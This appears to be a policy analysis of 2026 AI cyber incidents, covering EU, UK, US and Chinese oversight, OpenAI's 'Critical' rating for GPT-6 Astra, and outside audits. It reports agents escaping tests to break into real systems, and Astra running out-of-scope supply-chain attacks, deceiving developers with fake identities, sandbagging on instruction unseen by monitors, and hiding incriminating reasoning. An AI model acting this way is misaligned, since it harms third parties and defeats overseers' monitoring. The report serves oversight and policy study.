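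The threshold for reporting is hard to set. In Anthropic's large search, the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review, and the company ended up with the four cases it already knew about. A rule that covered every suspicious attempt would overwhelm a regulator. A rule that covered any unauthorised access to someone else's system, and any loss of administrator control over the developer's own, would have caught the important events of 2026 and little else.

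### Official responses

Models under test or in training also reached an Australian Medicare portal and US government websites, and Meta and Google had cases of their own. The Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate began inquiries, and Australia held a hearing on 6 October. The commission and Senate committees can compel companies to produce documents, so they could in principle obtain the internal records that OpenAI kept outside METR and Redwood's remit.

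The White House remained opposed to new regulation. On 21 September Trump wrote that he would not "stifle" the industry's growth and that the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to" (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). He did not say which law the department would use or what would prompt it to act. Johnson also reports that the administration had made another, unpublished agreement with the leading developers on testing models before release.

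Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to leave the matter to the courts. He told Congress that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that the government should not give them one, because the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build". Former president Barack Obama objected that the United States does not regulate airlines, drug companies or food producers that way.

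A more basic weakness of liability is that a company can sue only if it knows who broke into its systems. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself but learned from OpenAI who was responsible. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know they had been attacked until Anthropic told them. Bessent's approach therefore depends on developers' willingness to report evidence against themselves, and fear of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look for it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that by December, mandatory incident reporting was among the leading proposals in Congress.

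## August 2026: binding powers in the EU, voluntary testing in the UK, and other governments' choices

The European Union already required incident reports while Congress was still discussing whether to mandate them. The EU's AI Act had imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Unlike California's SB 53, the EU's rules fully cover attacks that people carry out with a model's help, as well as those a model carries out alone. Two days before the Commission's powers began, its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on their break-ins, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

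Britain had the reverse arrangement. AISI had the testers and the experience that Brussels lacked, but no legal right to see a model.

### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 get extra time to comply, but the models in this dispute do not because they were released later.

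The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it, while Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and convince the Commission by other means that it complies.

The Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: "cyber offence", harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks by making them much easier to attempt or much more damaging. The Code's examples include automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits.

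A developer first tests what its model can do, trying hard enough to bring out any ability that a real attacker could. It then works out how those abilities could lead to harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. It compares this risk with limits it set in advance in its own safety framework. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, normally by the day the model goes on sale in the EU.

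Developers still assess themselves, but the AI Office receives their reports and can dispute them, whereas California's law leaves most of a framework's content to the company. If OpenAI's argument over the "ambiguous" wording of its framework had arisen under the EU's rules, a regulator could have demanded the documents and interpreted the wording itself.

### Outside evaluators and incident reports

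The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if they have made a real effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. They must send any outside reports to the AI Office.

The second exception could be generous. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that most leading evaluators are based outside the EU. It also promises criteria for evaluators under the Code, so the Commission had not yet decided who was qualified a year after publishing the Code. The developer chooses the evaluator in any case, and an independent evaluator isn't necessarily competent. A respected outside firm built the test environments from which Anthropic's models broke into real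 companies.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company. Both periods run from when the company learns, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved. The rule does not require anyone to die or be injured, so it fits the July break-ins much better than California's does.

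On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders at Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic found its first three cases on 24 July, which would have given it until 29 July. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, but neither they nor the Commission have said on which day.

Whether the law covered every model involved is also debatable. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but signatories to the Code promise to report incidents throughout a model's life. OpenAI never intended to release one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, so it could argue that the Act did not apply to it. That argument is weaker for the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

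### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, and can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to improve its safeguards and, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

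EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

The Commission first used these powers in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, describes two separate sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to the 30 or more companies and concerned copyright and training data. The number that received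 security questions is therefore unclear and may be much smaller, although many accounts give the impression that all of the companies had to explain their security.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. She also thought some of the industry's warnings about its own products might be marketing, but argued that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

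By her argument, a regulator can hold a developer to its own claims without deciding whether they are exaggerated. If regulators did this consistently, though, companies would learn to describe their models more mildly. The Code partly guards against this by requiring tests whatever a company says in public.

On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, Arab48 reported. A request does not itself mean that a company has broken the law. The threat of a fine for misleading answers gives companies a reason to check their facts before reassuring officials. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's belief until July that its test environments were sealed.

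A recall also cannot remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A fine might deter the developer from publishing its next model, but only if the developer does business in Europe.

### Testing a model without early access

Once a developer sells a model in the EU, the Commission can demand access to it and fine the developer for refusing. The Commission has much less power before the sale, because the developer's report is not due until release and the Act exempts most earlier testing. A developer can also leave Europe out of a launch.

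In April, Claude Mythos Preview was not available in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier argued that because Anthropic had signed the Code, it had to assess and reduce the risks even of services it might not offer there, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. His position is reasonable, because someone using a model in another country can attack a European hospital. But this duty did not give the Commission access to the model, and the Commission could not have enforced the duty until August.

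The EU therefore negotiated with developers for access to their models. OpenAI offered access without being asked, and the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not yet discussed access in concrete terms, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The terms took months to agree. One open question was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

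The US government at first opposed giving the model to foreign governments, according to sources close to the talks cited in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. The June export controls then complicated the negotiations further. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic's chosen partners. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra within a week of its launch.

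The delay probably harmed European security less than the long negotiations suggest. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, pointed out that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with less sophisticated models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The delay did more damage to oversight, because officials had to judge the year's most disputed model without examining it. When access came, it went to ENISA, which helps defend networks, rather than to the AI Office, which enforces the Act.

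The Commission also needs people who can run such tests. It plans to support a European evaluation centre that covers cybersecurity, but not until 2027. A separate platform, due by the end of 2026, will test how useful models are to defenders rather than whether they comply with the law. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was also working on its own secure test environments. For now, the Commission relies heavily on others. For example, it cited AISI in its July plan when describing how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing.

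The plan also promises a "blueprint" for how developers should give European organisations access to restricted models. It will set out criteria for choosing recipients and a procedure in case a company or a foreign government cuts off access. The blueprint won't create new obligations, so European banks might find it easier to make their case to Anthropic, but the company could still refuse them.

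### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to makers of software and connected devices in general. It will require them to design products sold in the EU securely and to handle vulnerabilities properly, but most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027. The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a national response team and ENISA a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

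This gives governments information about attacks that does not depend on AI developers. If AI tools led to many new attacks, ENISA could see the number of exploited flaws rise, though it would still have to find out which attackers had used AI.

The duty covers only flaws that a malicious actor has used. Makers do not have to report any of the thousands of flaws Mythos found unless someone exploits them, even though an unexploited flaw can be an emergency. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline to protect themselves after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. There is a case for the narrow rule, however, because a central list of every unrepaired flaw would overwhelm the people reading it and be extremely valuable to a thief.

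It is also unclear how the definition applies when an AI agent exploits a flaw during a test, as OpenAI's agents did, because there may be no malicious actor even if the damage is the same. A sensible maker would report the flaw anyway, since it can rarely know at first who the intruder was.

### What AISI's access rests on

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Developers have had good reasons to cooperate. AISI has found dozens of weaknesses in models before release, so the companies could fix them, and a favourable result from a government tester is worth more than a company's own.

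According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. American organisations were able to test it. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

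Anthropic did not explain its decision. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, reported that some British officials suspected Washington had asked the company to withhold the model, but had no confirmation. The Cabinet Office had reportedly already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean. On 25 September, Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* described reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. If so, AISI now needed the US government's consent as well as the companies' goodwill. AISI did not lose all access, since it published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

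A developer that withdrew from voluntary testing altogether would break no British law. AISI could still buy access to a model on general sale, but it would get the version with safeguards. If the model refused a request, testers would learn little about what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. They could not test a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1. They could still test open-weight models, but with less to compare them with, they would find it harder to estimate how far those models lag behind the frontier. European officials would lose the same information, because they use AISI's published results.

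A government in this position would probably learn about a new model's abilities from the company's system card, much as finance officials did with Mythos in April.

### The argument for a British law

The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier models. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes how the debate has put AISI in a delicate position, because the institute depends on the companies that a new law would regulate.

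The simplest law would require any developer selling a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it first. AISI would no longer depend on developers' goodwill for access, but the law would not resolve a conflict with Washington. If American export controls prohibited Anthropic from handing over a model, Britain could only keep the model off its own market. British companies could not then use it for defence, while attackers elsewhere might have it. A developer forced to cooperate could also do the minimum. AISI's best work has depended on companies switching off safeguards for its testers and explaining how those safeguards work, which is harder to require by law than access.

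These are good reasons to write the law carefully, and perhaps to agree on it with other countries, but they don't make the present arrangement safe. AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though there was no law to provoke the developer. A legal duty would at least require a company to give its reasons.

Ministers have so far preferred funding and persuasion. In October the government announced another £120 million for AISI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. The EU's Code already requires something close to this, but Burnham only asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,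 calls for global action* reported that he cited a letter in which AISI warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations".

The bill he did promise to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, regulates organisations that attackers might target. It would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Like the bank supervisors' demands in the spring, these measures would not give the government any information about a model before its release.

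### China's rules and the channel with Washington

China has required something close to licensing since August 2023, when its rules on generative AI took effect. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. The assessment focuses on forbidden content rather than hacking. The rules apply to services inside China, so they do little to stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model that people abroad can download.

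China's duty to report software vulnerabilities is much broader than the EU's. Since September 2021, software makers have had two days to report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The reports give the state early notice of flaws that its defenders could repair and its intelligence services could use, and AI will increase the number of flaws reported.

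On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on the technology. The channel's most obvious use is to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might reasonably mistake the break-in for a US government attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

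The channel places no duty on developers, and a government can pass on only what it knows. During the Hugging Face break-in, American officials could not have explained anything to a foreign victim until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, a week after the attack ended.

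## August to December 2026: GPT-6 Astra, the cryptography disclosures and reliance on a developer's rating

On 7 August 2026, 18 days after tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level on its danger scale, in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company reached this view after internal tests and expert assessments. Astra had taken no part in the break-in. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating, which it had never given to a model before. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with the strongest cyber functions withheld.

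Outsiders later confirmed much of OpenAI's rating, so believing it requires little trust in the company. The decision to release the model depended on OpenAI's own judgement that its safeguards were good enough, so accepting that decision requires more trust.

### What counts as "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two ways for a model to reach the level. The first is to build, with no human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to plan and carry out a complete attack of a new kind on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Exploiting a known flaw would not meet either condition, and neither would finding a single new flaw in a neglected program. A result would also not count if a tester had steered the model through the hard parts.

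OpenAI published its evidence on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that test uses known flaws, and the model's training data might have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that became public only that summer. During this test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

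This is good evidence of zero-day exploits in well-protected software. OpenAI described one browser, one operating system and one browser component, and whether these count as "many" systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI also did not explain how much the experts helped, although the threshold requires a model to work without human intervention.

The best support for the second condition came three months later from AISI's Zero Energy range. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. But the target was somewhat less secure than "hardened" suggests. Help Net Security reports that AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation.

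### Who decides, and what follows

A committee of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, with or without the group. The board can reverse the decision and one of its committees can review it, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires a "High" model to have adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging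 Face* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

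OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, since it restarted the run only after setting new requirements. A critic can answer that OpenAI wrote the standard while still developing the model the standard was for. The framework doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to approve the standard, so the company could end the halt by deciding that its new rules were sufficient. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained that even for "High" models it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". SB 53 also gives the framework's wording legal weight in California.

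### A dangerous model on general sale

OpenAI restricted some of Astra's functions rather than the whole model. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and other defenders were to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else got a version that refuses such work, with automated monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these monitors might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

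Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, so anyone who wanted to misuse it first had to get access. By contrast, anyone can buy Astra, and the protection against misuse is the refusals, filters and monitors that keep customers from using the model's full ability. If these safeguards fail, a customer could obtain the capabilities rated Critical.

### AISI's test of unrequested attacks

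Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack software outside the scope of a simulated security exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

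Neither that article nor Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the number of runs. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% intervals would then be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. Two models equally likely to attack would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests, so its rate of zero is weaker evidence.

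In many cases Astra first checked whether it was allowed to attack, and an automatic response left the decision to the model's own judgement. It sometimes took this ambiguous reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2% therefore does not measure how often Astra disobeyed clear orders. After AISI rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

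AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, so the figure shows how often the safeguards would need to intervene, not how often the released product would do the same. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. The true rate could be higher or lower, because a model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better if it thinks testers are watching.

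In its own tests, OpenAI had found the opposite. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had escaped from in July, and placed tempting targets nearby. With the cyber safeguards off, Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both results can be right, because a model that avoids one kind of shortcut may still take another. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded a caution in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

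The system card also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitors relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

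### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, but shelved the release in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what it had done.

That month OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, because a research model in training had gained limited internet access on 20 September despite the new isolation. The company disclosed this in November.

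Cancelling a planned launch costs money and gives competitors an opportunity, so the cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI set the right threshold for release. Jain's explanation includes no score, and outsiders cannot tell how much worse the shelved model was than the one already on sale, which had also gone beyond its scope in AISI's test.

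### Why low ratings are harder to check

A failed attempt proves less than a successful one, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of capability testing in its framework as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Testers with no commercial interest can also underestimate a model, as AISI did when it predicted that Zero Energy would outlast 2026. In 2025 the American centre, CAISI, at first misjudged whether attackers could exploit two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers first thought the flaws useless to attackers because of the product's other protections, but on further analysis found an attack that worked about half the time.

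Even with good tools, it takes many failures to show that success is rare. Suppose a developer claims that its model succeeds at a certain attack less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n failures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 attempts. The table shows how many failures in a row are needed to support three such claims at 95% confidence, and what they would cost at $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

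| Claim about the success rate | Failures needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | $4,900 |
| Below 1% | 299 | $50,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | $503,000 |

A developer can afford to run any of these tests, but AISI made only 12 attempts with each Astra model. Even a 1% success rate is not very reassuring if attackers can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would give them a 63% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that attackers do no better than the testers, so 300 failures with a bad prompt are little evidence that attackers would fail with a better one.

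More attempts don't help if the model deliberately underperforms. Astra did this when OpenAI instructed it to, and the company's monitors didn't notice. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted, but the experiment shows that the monitors could miss it. The framework's remedy is to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability, but someone must first suspect that the score is too low.

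Tests also can't measure further improvement once a model gets the top score. If a model scores 100% on ExploitBench, a better successor can only score the same, and its developer could truthfully report no increase. AISI now has this problem with Zero Energy and, according to Mathur, plans a new version with stronger network isolation and separate starting points inside and outside the network.

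Safeguards raise the same difficulties, and the company that builds them does much of the testing. In one set of jailbreak tests in the system card, OpenAI used prompts that automated attackers had developed against its earlier models. It acknowledged that those models were bound to score worse on these prompts, which makes Astra look better by comparison. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. That makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to refuse familiar attacks, but a criminal may try something that neither automated attacker did.

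### What developers can say in reply

Developers' first answer is that they rate models cautiously when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February and again on 7 August, when it tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure of the rating. OpenAI estimated that its new internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and the pauses delayed its research. A company trying to understate its model's abilities is unlikely to have accepted these burdens voluntarily.

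However, a cautious capability rating does not mean that the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI could sell a Critical model once it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for that judgment. Caution at the top of the scale also does not show whether the lower ratings are right. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at "High" after the Hugging Face break-in, in which Sol had taken part. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which supports the lower rating, though less firmly than Astra's successes support the higher one.

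Outside testing is a better answer. In September, AISI used access that OpenAI had given it to find a problem that OpenAI's honeypots had not. But under the framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants outside testing of its capabilities, and commits to it only when "available and feasible". AISI also drew on past incidents to judge the models' behaviour, and it described the search for kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown as an urgent open problem.

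On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They would first have to show that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI had reported in a September system card that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, so a strict version of this rule might have delayed Astra.

### Anthropic's result and the encryption rumours

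The same day, Anthropic tried to end a week of rumours that an AI company had broken the encryption that protects much of the internet. The rumours concerned 2048-bit RSA, a widely used method whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard the story "from a few people", and Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the speculation, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

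Anthropic's paper was about lattice-based cryptography, not RSA. Lattice-based cryptography hides information using grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and two recent standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to protect data against future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind it. The new method would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*. It would also be much slower than attacks cryptographers already knew.

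The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 outside cryptographers who worked with Anthropic, examined the findings, and its members said that practical security had not changed. One of them, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the two standards. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

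Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, called the AI companies' silence during the rumours "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. A company that had broken RSA could prove it without revealing its method by publishing the prime factors of a well-known test number, which anyone could check by multiplying them. There is no comparable way for a company to prove that it has not broken RSA, so it can only deny the rumour and the public must decide whether to believe it.

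### The NSA's warning

On Wednesday 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption now in use. A US official said this discovery was different from the one Anthropic had published, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The official would not name the companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the Journal's questions. Both signed a statement supporting stronger protection, as did Amazon, Apple and others, so the signatures don't show which companies found the weaknesses.

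The NSA told the operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to its recommended encryption standards. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* says operators should find out which encryption methods their systems use, update the systems that issue and manage digital keys, and move web connections to a newer protocol. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that they should isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately.

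Most of this was already government policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a June order requiring agencies to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. New equipment for national security systems had to meet the standard from 1 January 2027, 30 days after the warning. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

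The two messages are compatible if the weakness is real but hard to exploit, or affects only some systems. There is good reason to upgrade quickly even without a working attack, because foreign intelligence services are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, and upgrading protects only future messages, not the copies those services already hold.

No outside group has publicly verified the private discovery in the way the cryptographers verified Anthropic's. The NSA presumably examined the discovery before issuing such an unusual warning, and the agency sells no AI models, so its judgement is better evidence than a company's announcement alone. But the public does not know which method is affected, how expensive an attack would be, or whether the weakness also affects the replacements that agencies are rushing to install.

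Several cryptographers nevertheless recommended continuing with the upgrades. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that organisations that stopped would still be using older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended combining several methods, so that an attacker would have to break more than one. Combining methods is sensible when nobody will name the weak one, but a hospital or bank with thousands of systems would still not know which to replace first.

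## September to December 2026: self-policing and outside auditors

The 21 cryptographers who examined Anthropic's findings in November had no model to sell, so they could judge the seriousness of the findings independently. Since the summer's break-ins, many people had wanted a similar check on developers' claims about hacking and safety. By the end of 2026, the White House, some states, the leading companies and many of their critics supported some form of independent audit, an examination of a developer's claims and practices by a body the developer does not control.

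Outside audits were easy to agree on. Auditors are usually private firms, so the White House could support them without creating a regulator. Companies could choose their own auditors and use a good report to reassure customers. States have few people who can test a frontier model, and an audit law makes developers pay for the expertise.

These groups did not all mean the same thing by an audit. An auditor might test whether a model can take over a network, check whether a company follows its own safety rules, or work out what happened after an incident, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. An accounting firm could check that a company follows its rules without running the model, but its report would not show whether the company had rated the model correctly.

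### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. AP names Sam Altman instead of Brockman, but Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies develop AI models.

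The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company promised to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator both check that the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

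Unlike California's SB 53, the promise about hacking clearly covers the July break-ins. But the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate. If a company wrongly rated a model "High" instead of "Critical", the auditor could confirm that every control for a "High" model worked without noticing the mistake.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and requires no single testing method, but that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

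A public promise might still have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead customers by breaking one. But a promise of "robust" controls is vague, and a company that promised to hire an auditor would keep its word even if the auditor were weak.

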